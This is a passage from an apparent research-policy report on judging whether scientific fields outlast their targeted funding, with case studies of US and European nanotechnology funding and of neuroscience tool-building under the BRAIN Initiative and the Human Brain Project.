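- The field is self-sustaining if, from 2023 to 2025, recruits paid by other funders at least match the people who leave, and the number of active authors stays within 15 percent of its 2023 level.
- It is shrinking if recruits replace fewer than half of those who leave.
- Anything else is undecided, and the evaluator will look again in 2028.

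The plan uses three-year totals because annual numbers fluctuate by chance. A field that recruits 20 people a year on average could easily recruit 15 one year and 25 the next. The plan does not require the field to match its peak size.

Some thresholds need a measurement from before the programme. Nothmann and colleagues advise funders to assess a field at the start, because participants find it very hard to describe conditions from a decade earlier.

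A threshold may turn out to be unreasonable, for example because a pandemic stopped universities from hiring for a year. The evaluator should then give the verdict under both the original and revised thresholds, and explain the change.

### One verdict or several

A single verdict on whether a field is established can hide large differences within it. In *Building the field of food systems research*, Pelletier, Bleecker and colleagues (2021) found that research on food systems was becoming established in Latin America, the Caribbean and South Africa but was less developed in the rest of Africa, Asia and the Middle East.

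Suppose a field has 400 researchers in one country, where 30 join and 20 leave each year, and 200 in another, where 2 join and 10 leave. Overall, 32 people join and 30 leave each year, so the field passes a replacement test even though it is disappearing from the second country.

The objection is a good reason to report more than one verdict, but not to divide a field without limit. If a field is split into 15 subfields of 40 people each, a few will seem to be dying by chance. Countries and subfields also rely on one another. A country may train no doctoral students in a field and still sustain it by hiring researchers trained abroad, so its recruitment and training figures should be examined separately. The evaluator should choose a few countries or subfields in advance, preferably ones where the funding ended differently, and report a verdict for each alongside the overall one.

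### What existing frameworks omit

Funders have checklists for judging a field's strength. *The Strong Field Framework*, from the James Irvine Foundation, has five components: shared identity, standards of practice, a knowledge base, leadership and grassroots support, and funding and supporting policy. *Alliance members' roles in collective field-building* (Di Ruggiero et al., 2017) lists similar requirements for applied health research, including organised funding, training and a core group of scientific leaders.

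Such lists help a funder see what a young field lacks, but they are poorly suited to judging survival. They count funding as a strength regardless of its source, so a field that depends entirely on one foundation could score well a year before the foundation leaves. A field absorbed into others would score badly on shared identity even if its work was flourishing. Practical guidance is also limited. *Frameworks for evaluating health research capacity strengthening*, a study of the frameworks health funders use, recommends giving evaluators more accessible information about how to carry out an evaluation.

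Pelletier and colleagues applied Di Ruggiero's framework to a five-year food, environment and health programme at Canada's International Development Research Centre, and judged that the programme matched six of the framework's seven features. They collected their data from May to July 2019, as the programme was ending, and everyone they interviewed had received money from the centre or worked with it. One adviser told them that enough capacity existed for the work to continue if the centre's investment disappeared. An evaluator could now check that claim, which was not possible in 2019.

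Hemingway, Lyons and colleagues (2020), in *A national initiative in data science for health*, came closer to measuring what a field needs to sustain itself. They evaluated Britain's Farr Institute, which ran from 2013 to 2018, on six criteria, including training new kinds of experts and reorganising universities. They counted 48 doctoral students, three new master's courses and 27 new tenured posts. But a larger institute, Health Data Research UK, replaced it, so these figures are weak evidence of whether the field could survive without dedicated money.

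The four evaluations that Nothmann and colleagues reviewed also put more weight on growth than on independence. In one, researchers counted papers on early mathematics teaching in prominent early childhood education journals and found 50 in the five years before 2012 and 304 from 2018 to 2022. The Heising-Simons Foundation was still funding work on the subject throughout the second period, as part of about $107 million in grants it made from 2011 to 2023.

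The Student Experience Research Network may be a better test. It closed in 2023 after awarding $3.3 million in final grants, so useful counts of papers should be possible from about 2026, or later if grantees spent the money slowly.

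## Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology has had a named national programme in the United States since 2001 and has received tens of billions of dollars of public money. This seems to make it well suited to these indicators, but its funding has not ended as cleanly as the Whitaker Foundation's did. By 2026, some of it had shrunk, some had merged with funding for quantum technology, and a large part was continuing under the old name.

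### What the initiative's budget measures

President Clinton proposed the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and Congress put it into law in 2003. According to the National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2025), the law created no new funding agency and left existing agencies to support nanotechnology from their own budgets. Each agency reports its nanotechnology spending every year, and the initiative's budget is the sum of those amounts.

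The total can therefore change when an agency changes what it counts. NASA's figures now include work by its science directorate that it did not report in earlier years, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026). The same document lists the National Science Foundation's (NSF) nanotechnology spending for 2024 as $453.0 million, while NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* gives $362.55 million. The higher figure is actual spending and the lower one is a plan, which may explain part of the gap of about $90 million. Officials also classified $230 million of federal research awards to small companies in 2023 as nanotechnology, although some agencies don't mention the subject when they invite applications.

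Some of the initiative's budget is targeted funding, such as the money an agency reserves for a nanotechnology facility, but some is probably ordinary support for chemistry, physics or medicine that an official has classified as nanotechnology. The budget tables give only the combined figure, so an evaluator can't tell how much money would disappear if the initiative closed.

### Funding since 2001

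Funding for the US National Nanotechnology Initiative from 2001 to 2020 totaled almost $29 billion, counting the 2020 request, according to the legal news site JD Supra. That averages about $1.45 billion a year, or roughly $2.1 billion in 2024 dollars if agencies spent the average dollar in about 2010, when US consumer prices were some 30 percent below their 2024 level. Agencies spent $2.25 billion in 2024, so the initiative was about as large in real terms as it had been on average over its first twenty years.

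The National Nanotechnology Initiative's budget seems to have dipped and recovered. The president requested just over $1.4 billion for 2020, or about $1.7 billion in 2024 dollars. The request for 2025 was a record $2.2 billion, according to the *NNI Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget*. The recovery was probably smaller than these figures suggest, because agencies have widened what they report and because Congress can provide much more than the president requests.

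The cumulative total has since reached nearly $47 billion, including the request for 2026. An extra $18 billion over six budgets would average $3 billion a year, well above the $2.25 billion that agencies spent in 2024. The pandemic probably accounts for most of the difference. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which develops vaccines and treatments for emergencies, reported $4.95 billion of supplementary nanotechnology spending on COVID-19 work from 2020 to 2022. Without it, the average is about $2.2 billion a year. The nanotechnology label is defensible, since the mRNA vaccines are delivered in particles of fat roughly 100 nanometres across, but few people would say the government was building up nanotechnology as a field when it paid for them.

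The next table gives the latest figures from the National Science and Technology Council, in millions of current dollars.

| Agency | 2024, actual | 2025, estimate | 2026, request | Change, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 764.9 | 761.7 | 459.0 | –40% |
| Department of Energy | 469.9 | 448.2 | 368.0 | –22% |
| National Science Foundation | 453.0 | 403.9 | 131.1 | –71% |
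| Department of War (formerly Defense) | 374.2 | 360.7 | 394.2 | +5% |
| NASA | 80.1 | 57.0 | 27.1 | –66% |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 52.8 | 44.6 | 38.3 | –27% |
| All others | 53.4 | 46.3 | 31.4 | –41% |
| Total | 2,248.3 | 2,122.4 | 1,449.1 | –36% |

If prices rise by 3 percent a year, the proposed cut from 2024 to 2026 is about 39 percent in real terms. It would leave the initiative with roughly two-thirds of its long-run average funding.

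This was part of wider cuts in the president's request for 2026, which Congress largely rejected, according to *President’s FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026) from FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies. Many agencies received roughly flat funding, and NSF got $8.75 billion, more than twice what the president had requested for it. But an agency with a flat budget can still spend less on nanotechnology, and NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), published in April, still listed its nanotechnology spending for 2026 as "TBD".

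For 2027 the president again proposed to cut NSF by 55 percent. The agency's spending on nanotechnology would fall by 68 percent from the 2025 level, compared with 32 percent for artificial intelligence and 37 percent for quantum information science. The $131.13 million requested for nanotechnology is the same as the previous year's request, so officials may have carried it over. Nanotechnology is also no longer among NSF's stated priorities, which are now artificial intelligence, quantum information science, biotechnology, and advanced materials and manufacturing.

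If each agency counts as a separate funder, nanotechnology's effective number of funders was about 4.4 in 2024 and would have been 4.0 under the 2026 request. This spread gives less protection than it suggests, because all these agencies answer to the same president and Congress, so their budgets can fall together. The National Academies also consider nanotechnology particularly vulnerable because no single agency or discipline will defend it when federal research money is short. The spread of funders protects the research better than it protects the label, since a chemist could still apply to NSF's chemistry programme if NSF stopped counting nanotechnology spending.

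Under the 2026 budget request, NSF's directorate for mathematical and physical sciences, which covers chemistry, physics and materials research, would have reported no nanotechnology spending, down from a planned $119.34 million in 2024. Its spending on quantum information science would have stayed at $152.86 million. Since quantum devices often depend on structures a few nanometres across, some of the same laboratories could presumably have applied for the quantum money.

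### Facilities that changed their name

The initiative's most visible creations are shared facilities, where researchers from many universities and companies use microscopes and fabrication equipment they could not afford alone. The Department of Energy runs five, the National Institute of Standards and Technology runs one, and the National Cancer Institute supports a laboratory that characterises nanomaterials for medicine. NSF funded a network of 16 university sites, the National Nanotechnology Coordinated Infrastructure, from 2015 to 2025. Wang and colleagues noted that NSF's funding for most of its multidisciplinary nanotechnology centres had ended before then.

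Each site in the network received about $1 million a year, which was enough for staff and training but not for new equipment. A state-of-the-art transmission electron microscope costs $3–4 million, according to the National Academies, plus up to $500,000 to prepare the room and $200,000–300,000 a year for a service contract. Universities therefore had to get most of the money for renewing equipment from other sources.

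NSF replaced the network in 2026 with the National Quantum and Nanotechnology Infrastructure. The announcement, *NSF launches $100M National Quantum and Nanotechnology Research Infrastructure program*, offers up to $100 million over five years for up to 16 sites, and applications closed in May 2026. With 16 sites, that averages at most $1.25 million per site each year, somewhat more than before, but the sites now also have to serve quantum engineers. NSF says it made the change because quantum information engineering increasingly needs infrastructure.

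By the report's definitions this is a merger, and a fairly gentle one, since the title still includes nanotechnology. These facilities have also changed their purpose before. NSF states that it has invested in nanotechnology infrastructure for nearly 50 years, so it started more than twenty years before the initiative. Some of the facilities that an evaluator might credit to the initiative therefore belong to an older line of microfabrication laboratories whose labels have changed over time.

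Universities also run many facilities of their own, and these are better evidence of what would last. The National Academies list 15 major research universities with nanotechnology facilities outside the NSF network, which together appear to serve thousands of users a year. Almost all such facilities received federal money for major equipment or grew out of earlier federal centres. Universities now pay for much of the facilities' upkeep because chemists, engineers and biologists all use them. Like the Institute for Systems Research at Maryland, these facilities can survive even if their users don't form a single field.

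### Europe's earlier exit

The European Union dropped the name from its research policy sooner. Nanotechnology had its own scheme in two of the Union's multi-year research funding plans, the Sixth Framework Programme (2002–2006) and the Seventh (2007–2013). The next plan, Horizon 2020 (2014–2020), grouped it with advanced materials, manufacturing and biotechnology. Horizon Europe, which began in 2021, has no main heading for it and places materials research in a cluster called "Digital, Industry and Space".

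Nanotechnology lost its own heading in European funding in 2021. European nanoscientists can still apply under the newer headings, so the change is closer to absorption by the funder than to a withdrawal of money. Evaluators can compare Europe with the United States, where agencies were still reporting record nanotechnology budgets at the time. If papers lag funding by two to three years, any effect on European papers should have begun to appear in 2023 or 2024.

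Targeted funding for nanotechnology as a whole had not ended by October 2026. In the United States it had shrunk a little by 2025, its shared facilities had merged with quantum technology, and the president had proposed much deeper cuts that had not become law. The indicators therefore cannot yet show whether nanotechnology survives the end of this funding, but several show how far it became a field with that support.

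### Papers with and without the word

The National Academies measured the share of papers in Scopus with a word beginning with "nano" in the title, abstract or keywords, leaving out units such as nanosecond. The share rose rapidly between 2004 and 2009 and has risen more slowly since. The Academies attribute the rapid growth to the law signed in December 2003, which is doubtful because, with the usual publication lag, the law could hardly have affected papers before 2006. Porter and colleagues' counts had already doubled between 2000 and 2005. The share also covers papers worldwide, including those from countries such as China that have large programmes of their own.

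Comparing papers with and without a "nano" word is a better test for relabelling. In Porter and colleagues' data for 2005, about 64 percent of the papers that matched any nanotechnology term contained a word beginning with "nano", compared with about 65 percent in Wang and colleagues' data for 1991 to 2017. The comparison is crude, because Wang and colleagues used a longer list of terms and their figure is an average over 27 years. Still, it gives no sign that researchers were abandoning the word by 2017, even though American funding had declined for part of the previous decade.

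Researchers in other countries, however, may have kept using the word. A programme's effect on vocabulary should be clearest among the people it funded, so the evaluator should repeat the calculation for American and European authors separately, year by year. The ratio needs to come from papers on specific materials, such as quantum dots or carbon nanotubes, rather than from searches for microscopy terms, which bring in too much unrelated work.

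### Collaboration, journals and degrees

Nanotechnology has the giant component that Bettencourt and Kaiser treat as the sign of a new field, but the comparison group in the Sloan study had one too, so it is weak evidence that nanotechnology is a new field.

Sociologists who studied nanoscientists' work have tended to stress the role of disciplines. Louvel (2015), in *Effects of interdisciplinarity on disciplines*, cites Schummer, Rafols and Meyer, and Marcovich and Shinn for showing how much existing disciplines still shape nanoscience. In Marcovich and Shinn's account, scientists occasionally venture into the borderland of their discipline, which pulls them back like gravity. If they are right, the connected network partly records these trips.

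The National Academies found that no discipline dominates nanotechnology publications, and take this as a sign that different intellectual perspectives drive the subject forward. The same spread would result if chemists, physicists and biologists each used the word for their own separate work. To distinguish the two explanations, the evaluator has to check whether nanotechnology papers in one discipline cite nanotechnology papers in the others more often than that discipline usually cites the others.

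Dedicated journals have multiplied, but most nanotechnology papers appear elsewhere. The Web of Science's nanotechnology category more than tripled in size between 2005 and 2017, yet it contains only 21 percent of the papers Wang and colleagues found in their full search, and about 5 percent of the food science papers. Food scientists who used nanoscale methods evidently wrote for others in their own subject.

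Degree programmes provide the weakest evidence that nanotechnology is a separate field. The National Academies report that the United States has few bachelor's, master's or doctoral programmes in nanotechnology, and that students instead learn it while taking degrees in engineering, physics, chemistry, materials science or the life sciences. They compare this with the design of the initiative, which also worked through existing institutions. In Mullins's terms, nanotechnology never acquired its own regular process for training and recruitment, even at the height of its funding.

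Agencies in the National Nanotechnology Initiative spent $26.6 million on education and workforce development in 2024, about 1 percent of the initiative's total. Research grants also paid for many doctoral students, but those students earned degrees in the departments where they worked. The initiative concentrated on research and equipment, whereas the Whitaker Foundation, with a far smaller budget, concentrated on departments.

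The label on education funding is changing too. According to the National Science and Technology Council, NSF is using its nanoscience education programmes as a basis for training semiconductor workers. Chip makers use many of the same tools as nanoscience researchers, so a student may learn much the same things on a course with a different name.

### Labels in use

In the 2017 Economic Census, the US government's survey of businesses, more than 3,700 companies described their main business as nanotechnology research and development. They had over 171,000 employees and reported $42 billion in revenue. Evaluators should be cautious about these figures because Granqvist and colleagues found that the label was a very unreliable guide to a firm's work. But the census does show that thousands of firms were still willing to use the name sixteen years after the initiative began.

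Of the 15 universities on the National Academies' list, five have a facility with "nano" in its web address. This count misses some facilities that use the word in their names, because addresses are often abbreviated. The address of Purdue's Birck Nanotechnology Center, for example, doesn't include it. But the low count is consistent with the National Academies' remark that some university facilities may not describe themselves as nanotechnology infrastructure at all. If most of them had been built to house a distinct field, the name would probably be more prominent.

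Advocates of nanotechnology apply the name to work that others might classify differently. The National Academies list eight Nobel prizes awarded between 2007 and 2024 that drew on nanotechnology, including the 2024 chemistry prize for computational protein design. They point out that the underlying research took place decades before the awards, which in several cases means before the initiative existed. The initiative's latest annual report also highlights the 2025 chemistry prize for metal–organic frameworks, porous crystals that chemists discovered in the late 1980s. Such lists are good evidence that work at the nanoscale has been fruitful but poor evidence of a nanotechnology field, because the prizewinners could equally well count as successes for physics, chemistry and biology.

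In their 2025 review, the National Academies recommended that Congress rename the National Nanotechnology Initiative the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure" and direct it towards renewing and expanding shared equipment. They no longer regard nanotechnology as an emerging area of science. The recommendation was still under consideration in April 2026. If Congress accepts it, the initiative will serve more as a national laboratory service than as a programme for building a field.

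### What scientists in Ireland, France and California did with the label

Interviews can show why researchers kept or dropped a label. *Policy Makers' Influence on the Emergence of a New Scientific Discipline* (Battard, 2014) studied six research teams in Ireland, which began funding nanotechnology in 2001. The country set up nanotechnology research centres, including one at Trinity College Dublin, and a platform linking eight universities in the republic with two in Northern Ireland.

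Battard compared physical boundaries (such as laboratories and equipment), social boundaries (scientists' identity) and mental boundaries (how scientists frame problems). Policy makers had partly reorganised the physical boundaries to suit nanotechnology, but the social and mental ones still followed the established disciplines. Nanotechnology was central to some teams' identity and marginal to others', and some teams rejected it. Scientists from different backgrounds who shared a laboratory also ran into barriers to working together. Battard concluded that policy makers had limited influence because they could not steer how scientists think.

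The study covered only six teams in one small country, so it cannot show how common these responses were. It is still useful because nanotechnology there was a new national priority with new buildings, conditions in which a funder might expect to have the most influence. If the funding changed where people worked more than how they saw themselves, counting centres would give too favourable a picture of the field.

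Louvel reached a similar conclusion about nanomedicine, the use of nanotechnology in medicine, from 62 interviews in 2011 and 2012, 37 in France and 25 at four University of California campuses. The researchers worked to bring nanoscience into their own specialities and gain recognition for it there. They did not want to turn nanomedicine into a new discipline.

Louvel goes further than Battard in explaining who gained. Biologists needed the skills of chemists, physicists and engineers to make and measure tiny structures, which gave these specialists a strong position in training programmes and the academic job market. The specialists could also extend their own subjects to living things, publish the results in their own journals, and apply to more funders. Nanotechnology funding thus strengthened the disciplines it was supposed to blend. An evaluator who looked only for a new community would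 miss this effect, which may be one of the most lasting.

Louvel asked researchers about nanomedicine, where medicine and biology already had powerful institutions, so the findings may not apply to all of nanotechnology. Specialists in carbon nanotubes, for example, may feel more attached to the field. Both studies took place while nanotechnology still had targeted funding, which gave researchers a strong incentive to use the label. Their attachment to their disciplines is therefore more convincing than it would have been after a funding cut.

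### The goal that disappeared

The original promoters of nanotechnology wanted molecular manufacturing, which means building products by assembling molecules precisely. This goal was more specific than research at a certain scale. In *How Does a Grand Challenge Become Displaced?*, Grodal and O'Mahony followed five communities that pursued it between 1986 and 2005. They found that the methods that attracted a wide range of supporters also helped replace the goal with less ambitious ones.

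This fits with Grodal's other study of the same period, in which promoters first widened the definition of nanotechnology and later tried to narrow it. The two studies aren't independent, so they should count as one piece of evidence. Porter and colleagues' estimates for 2005 suggest how far the work had moved from the original goal of building with individual molecules. A definition limited to that goal would have kept less than 1 percent of the papers their broad search found.

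Whether nanotechnology survived therefore depends on which research the name refers to. A group working on molecular manufacturing might have been small enough to share problems and training, but it was never the main recipient of the money. The much larger body of research called nanotechnology includes drug delivery, computer chips, catalysts and coatings, whose specialists may have little reason to read one another's papers. A funder that broadens a topic to win support will probably find it harder to create a field in the sense used here.

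### A lasting field or a funding label

Nanotechnology may be an established field that has outgrown its early excitement, or it may be a label that funders applied to chemistry, physics and materials science and that researchers will drop when it stops bringing in money. Much of the available evidence fits both interpretations. The table lists the outcomes expected under each interpretation if the targeted funding ends.

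| Indicator | Lasting field | Funding label |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on nanoscale materials | Continue | Continue |
| Use of shared facilities | Continues | Continues |
| Papers with the word "nano" | Hold steady or fall slowly | Fall much faster than papers on the same materials |
| Citations between disciplines | Nanotechnology papers still cite one another across disciplines | Papers mostly cite their own discipline |
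| Degrees and posts | Universities keep nanotechnology programmes and refill posts | Few programmes exist, and posts revert to the disciplines |
| Researchers' work before the programme | Many took up new problems or methods | Most were already doing similar work |

The first two rows don't distinguish a lasting field from a funding label, although advocates cite them most often. Degrees are currently the strongest of the remaining evidence, and they favour the funding label because students still train almost entirely in the old disciplines. The interviews also favour the funding label. The share of papers using the word held steady up to 2017, which slightly favours a lasting field, but this is weak evidence while the word can still help researchers win grants.

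Calling nanotechnology a "funding label" is too dismissive, however, if it implies that the money changed nothing. Universities gained equipment that they still maintain, and chemists moved into biological problems. Arora and colleagues also found that the growth of the vocabulary had real intellectual foundations. The evidence best supports describing nanotechnology as a set of tools and problems that several disciplines share, without the recruitment and training that would make their users a field. This resembles absorption, except that most of the researchers never left their disciplines.

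Europe offers the best chance to test this soon. An evaluator could take researchers who held nanotechnology grants under the Sixth or Seventh Framework Programme and compare their papers from before 2002 with those from 2024 onwards. If their recent papers use methods learned under the programme but cite mainly their own disciplines, the funding changed how they work but did not create a lasting field. If those papers still cite nanotechnology work from other disciplines, and young researchers who never had such a grant do the same, the evidence that nanotechnology has lasted as a field would be much stronger than it is now.

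## Neuroscience tool-building

The BRAIN Initiative mostly funds instruments and methods, so its planners could reasonably count absorption into the rest of neuroscience as a success. An evaluator therefore has to track tool builders separately from the much larger number of tool users.

The initiative's funding is easier to trace than nanotechnology's, because Congress sets an amount for it each year instead of leaving agencies to classify their own spending. The funding has fallen steeply since 2023 but has not ended.

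### What the money bought

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses. Older electrodes usually picked up a few dozen cells at most, and much of the BRAIN funding has gone to devices that record many more. One modern silicon probe, Neuropixels, has 960 recording sites on a shank about as thin as a hair and can record from 384 of them at once.

Imaging is another way to watch neurons. Researchers alter the neurons so that they make a protein that glows when the cells are active, then film the cells through a microscope. Some of these microscopes are small enough for a mouse to carry on its head.

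The initiative also pays for cell atlases, which catalogue the brain's cell types. Researchers measure which genes are active in individual cells, group cells with similar patterns, and map where each type occurs. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* lists the atlas network among the initiative's priorities, along with a programme to map connections between neurons, another to develop ways to reach chosen cell types, and a newer one to measure behaviour alongside brain activity.

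The data tools include archives, shared file formats and modelling software. The initiative can separate tool-building strictly from other neuroscience. In one current programme, applicants may run experiments only to estimate a model's parameters or to test the tools they are delivering (Mollick, *The NIH BRAIN Theories, Models and Methods Program Application Information*).

Some important new tools did not come from BRAIN. For example, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the Allen Institute, the Gatsby Charitable Foundation and Wellcome paid for the first version of Neuropixels. BRAIN grants have paid for research that uses such probes, but an evaluator who credited the initiative with every laboratory that uses them would overstate its effect.

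### The budget since 2014

The NIH spent about $46 million on the initiative in 2014, $150 million in 2016, $400 million in 2018 and $500 million in 2020. The next table gives later years in millions of dollars. Base funding comes from the regular budgets of ten NIH institutes and centres, and the rest comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which scheduled a different amount for each year from 2017 to 2026. The 2026 figures come from *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill*, a letter from the president of the Society for Neuroscience.

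| Fiscal year | Cures Act | Base funding | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 152 | 468 | 620 | – |
| 2023 | 450 | 230 | 680 | +10% |
| 2024 | 172 | 230 | 402 | –41% |
| 2025 | 91 | 230 | 321 | –20% |
| 2026 | 195 | 234 | 429 | +34% |
| 2027, if base funding stays the same | 0 | 234 | 234 | –45% |

In 2023, when total funding peaked, Congress cut base funding by $238 million while temporary Cures Act funding rose by $298 million. About 80 percent of the increase therefore replaced base funding, and Congress did not restore the cut when the Cures Act money shrank in 2024.

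Soon after the cut, the NIH emailed applicants to some BRAIN programmes to say it had deactivated those grants, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. The site added that more recent proposals were also unlikely to succeed. The initiative's director, John Ngai, wrote at the time that it was choosing projects to disrupt the field's momentum as little as possible.

*U.S. BRAIN Initiative set to lose $81 million this year* (Askham, 2025) quotes the neuroscientist Cory Miller's estimate that the cumulative loss would reach roughly $1 billion by 2026. Compared with the 2023 budget, the next three budgets fell short by $278 million, $359 million and $251 million, a total of $888 million. Miller's estimate is therefore about right, though only if the baseline is 2023, when the programme's budget was the highest in its history. He thought the cuts had shelved the next step, finding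 out how the circuits and cell types that BRAIN had learned to target work in the human brain.

The end of this funding is hard to date because spending fell below half its peak in 2025, rose above half in 2026 and will probably fall below half again in 2027. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, $234 million in 2027 would buy about 31 percent of what the 2023 budget bought.

Appropriations also no longer match what laboratories receive each year, because the NIH now pays for more grants entirely in advance. A five-year grant of $500,000 a year then costs $2.5 million in its first year. A $50 million budget for new awards pays for 20 such grants instead of 100, but those 20 laboratories have secure money for five years. According to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill* (2026), this change contributed to a 37 percent fall in the number of neuroscience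 grants awarded in 2025. That figure covers all of neuroscience, so an evaluator can't attribute it to the cuts in BRAIN.

### The 2027 appropriation

In March 2026, 150 organisations asked Congress for $468 million to fund the BRAIN Initiative in 2027. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* notes that the NIH gave the programme the same amount in 2022. That was base funding alone, before Congress cut it. The request would raise total funding by only 9 percent from 2026 but double base funding. In their letter, which the Caregiver Action Network (2026) posted, the organisations warned that flat base funding would mean a cut of $195 million.

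The House Appropriations Committee approved its FY 2027 bill on 9 June. The committee's Democrats summarised it as providing no direct Cures Act funding. COSSA, an association of social science organisations, shows in its *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) that the NIH's total would rise by only $100 million, although the increases for individual institutes add up to about $330 million. The lapsed Cures Act money probably accounts for most of the difference.

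Two institutes lead the BRAIN Initiative. Under the House bill, the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke would get $62 million more, and the National Institute of Mental Health would get no increase. If all $62 million went to BRAIN, the programme would have about $296 million, 31 percent less than in 2026.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own text on 16 November. It proposes $49 billion for the NIH, according to WWNR Radio's *Capito Announces Proposed $110 Million for West Virginia Projects*, or about $1.8 billion more than in 2026. That leaves much more room to replace the Cures Act money than the House bill does. But BRAIN's budget still depends on how much the final law reserves for the initiative within the ten institutes and centres.

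Neither bill had become law by mid-November. A temporary measure holds federal spending at the previous year's level until 11 December, according to Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026). Some people close to the negotiations thought an agreement was achievable by the end of the year, while Patty Murray, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted another temporary measure until her party takes control of Congress in 2027. Such a measure would probably leave BRAIN with about $234 million a year, because the Cures Act scheduled no money for it after 2026.

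The NIH is still inviting applications. The Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *BHI Monthly Funding Opportunity Highlights* (2026) lists a BRAIN funding call for recordings inside the human brain, with a date in February 2029. But a published call is weak evidence of future funding, since the NIH withdrew some calls in 2024 after researchers had applied.

### Europe's Human Brain Project and EBRAINS

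The European Union ran its own large brain programme, the Human Brain Project, from October 2013 to September 2023. The project cost about €600 million, of which the EU paid roughly two-thirds. Its founder, Henry Markram, wanted to simulate a human brain on a supercomputer. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's aims and management, and the project later shifted towards shared atlases, simulation software and computing services.

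EBRAINS, a non-profit association in Brussels, now runs those services. The EU gave it about €38 million for 2024 to 2026, with further support from national partners and the institutions that host the services. The EU money comes to nearly €13 million a year, down from an average of about €40 million a year during the Human Brain Project. Support for the tools themselves fell less than these figures suggest, because the earlier money also paid for a great deal of research.

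Unlike BRAIN, the Human Brain Project has a clear end date, but the EU never fully withdrew its funding. The most informative test for EBRAINS will come when its EU grant runs out at the end of 2026. If another EU grant follows, EBRAINS will have outlasted the Human Brain Project but not shown that it can survive without EU funding. If national governments and universities pay instead, the effective number of funders will rise, and EBRAINS will depend less on any single EU decision.

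EBRAINS is open to researchers outside the Human Brain Project, so an evaluator should measure how much they use it. Registered accounts are a poor measure because many people sign up once and never return. The evaluator should instead count the people who ran a simulation or downloaded data in the past year, and separate those at former project institutions from everyone else. A service with 1,000 active users, 200 of them outside those institutions, has spread less than one with 500 active users, 350 of them outside.

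Some of the collaborations have continued. Human Brain Project participants that remained in EBRAINS include the Jülich research centre in Germany, which works on brain atlases, Aix-Marseille University, which models individual brains, and the University of Oslo, which organises shared data. The EU's CORDIS database lists the participants in each grant, so an evaluator could count the pairs of institutions that appear in both programmes. But institutions can share a grant without working together, so their joint papers are better evidence.

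Some of the tools predate the Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 and paid for improvements to them. Researchers began developing NEST, a program for simulating networks of neurons, in the 1990s, and engineers at the University of Manchester had already started work on SpiNNaker, a computer designed for such simulations. If NEST is still in use in 2035, that will be weak evidence that the project created something lasting, because NEST's developers had kept it going for years before the project began.

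### What the general indicators can show

While BRAIN still funds many of its grantees, it is difficult to test whether they would keep working on their topics without it. An evaluator could instead compare people who applied to the calls that the NIH deactivated in 2024 with people who applied to calls that continued. Deactivation ended the chances of strong and weak proposals alike, so this comparison avoids some of the bias that arises when a panel rejects the weaker applicants. But the NIH chose which programmes to end, and may have ended those with the least promising topics.

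The study of Swedish grants found that rejected applicants moved towards a call's topic as much as winners did. If the same is true of BRAIN, many of the researchers who lost their chance at its funding in 2024 will keep building tools with other money. An evaluator can check NIH grant records to see whether they later won institute grants for similar work, and read their papers to see whether they are still developing tools or only using them.

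To measure collaboration between engineers and neuroscientists, the evaluator must know each author's discipline before the programme, and can identify it from their papers before 2014. The evaluator should then compare the share of co-authorship links that cross the two disciplines with the share expected if people chose co-authors at random. In a group of 100 engineers and 300 neuroscientists, about 37.5 percent of links would cross by chance (2 × 0.25 × 0.75). If 15 percent do, the ratio of observed to expected links is 0.4.

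If 40 of the engineers then leave, the expected share falls to about 28 percent. An observed share of 11 percent would still give a ratio of 0.4, so the remaining engineers and neuroscientists would be as willing to work together as before. Counting cross-disciplinary papers alone would not distinguish the loss of engineers from a decline in collaboration among those who stayed.

Funding rules still encourage such teams. The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026) describes a new programme that offers around $1 million a year to teams of three to six investigators, who must coordinate closely and share their results. The NIH announced it on 31 August 2026 and gave applicants 38 days, which probably favours existing teams over engineers and neuroscientists who have not yet met. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments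 of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* would direct agencies to allow at least 60 days for most calls where practicable.

The existence of specialist journals is almost useless as evidence here because the main ones predate the BRAIN Initiative. The *Journal of Neuroscience Methods* began in 1979 and the *Journal of Neural Engineering* in 2004. The evaluator can still count the researchers who publish papers on new tools in these journals without acknowledging BRAIN funding.

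Training is more promising. The initiative says it will emphasise developing early-stage investigators, and engineers can also enter the field without it, because some biomedical engineering students learn to make electrodes and analyse neural signals. Any damage is more likely to show in the initiative's own fellowships, particularly among neuroscientists who wanted to learn engineering.

Researchers' names for themselves are not much use as a measure, because BRAIN never had a single name for them. A person who builds probes may call herself a neural engineer, a physicist or a systems neuroscientist, and none of those names came from the programme. The annual BRAIN Initiative Conference is at least visible, and Montojo (2026), in *From Discovery to Hope*, describes attending it that year. But the programme is still making grants, so the conference's continuing is not evidence of independence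 from it.

### Whether laboratories keep using the tools

For a tool-building programme, continued use and maintenance of the tools matter more than any of these indicators. An abandoned tool is a failure even if its inventors keep publishing together, and a useful tool may spread after they have all retired.

| What to measure | Where to look | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories using the tool | Methods sections of papers, suppliers' sales records | Users whose grants encouraged them to adopt it |
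| Upkeep of software | Public code repositories, bug reports | Stable software needs few updates |
| Commercial supply | Price lists, repair contracts, number of suppliers | Customers may pay with the original funder's grants |
| Shared data | New deposits, reuse in papers by other groups | Funders often require researchers to deposit data |

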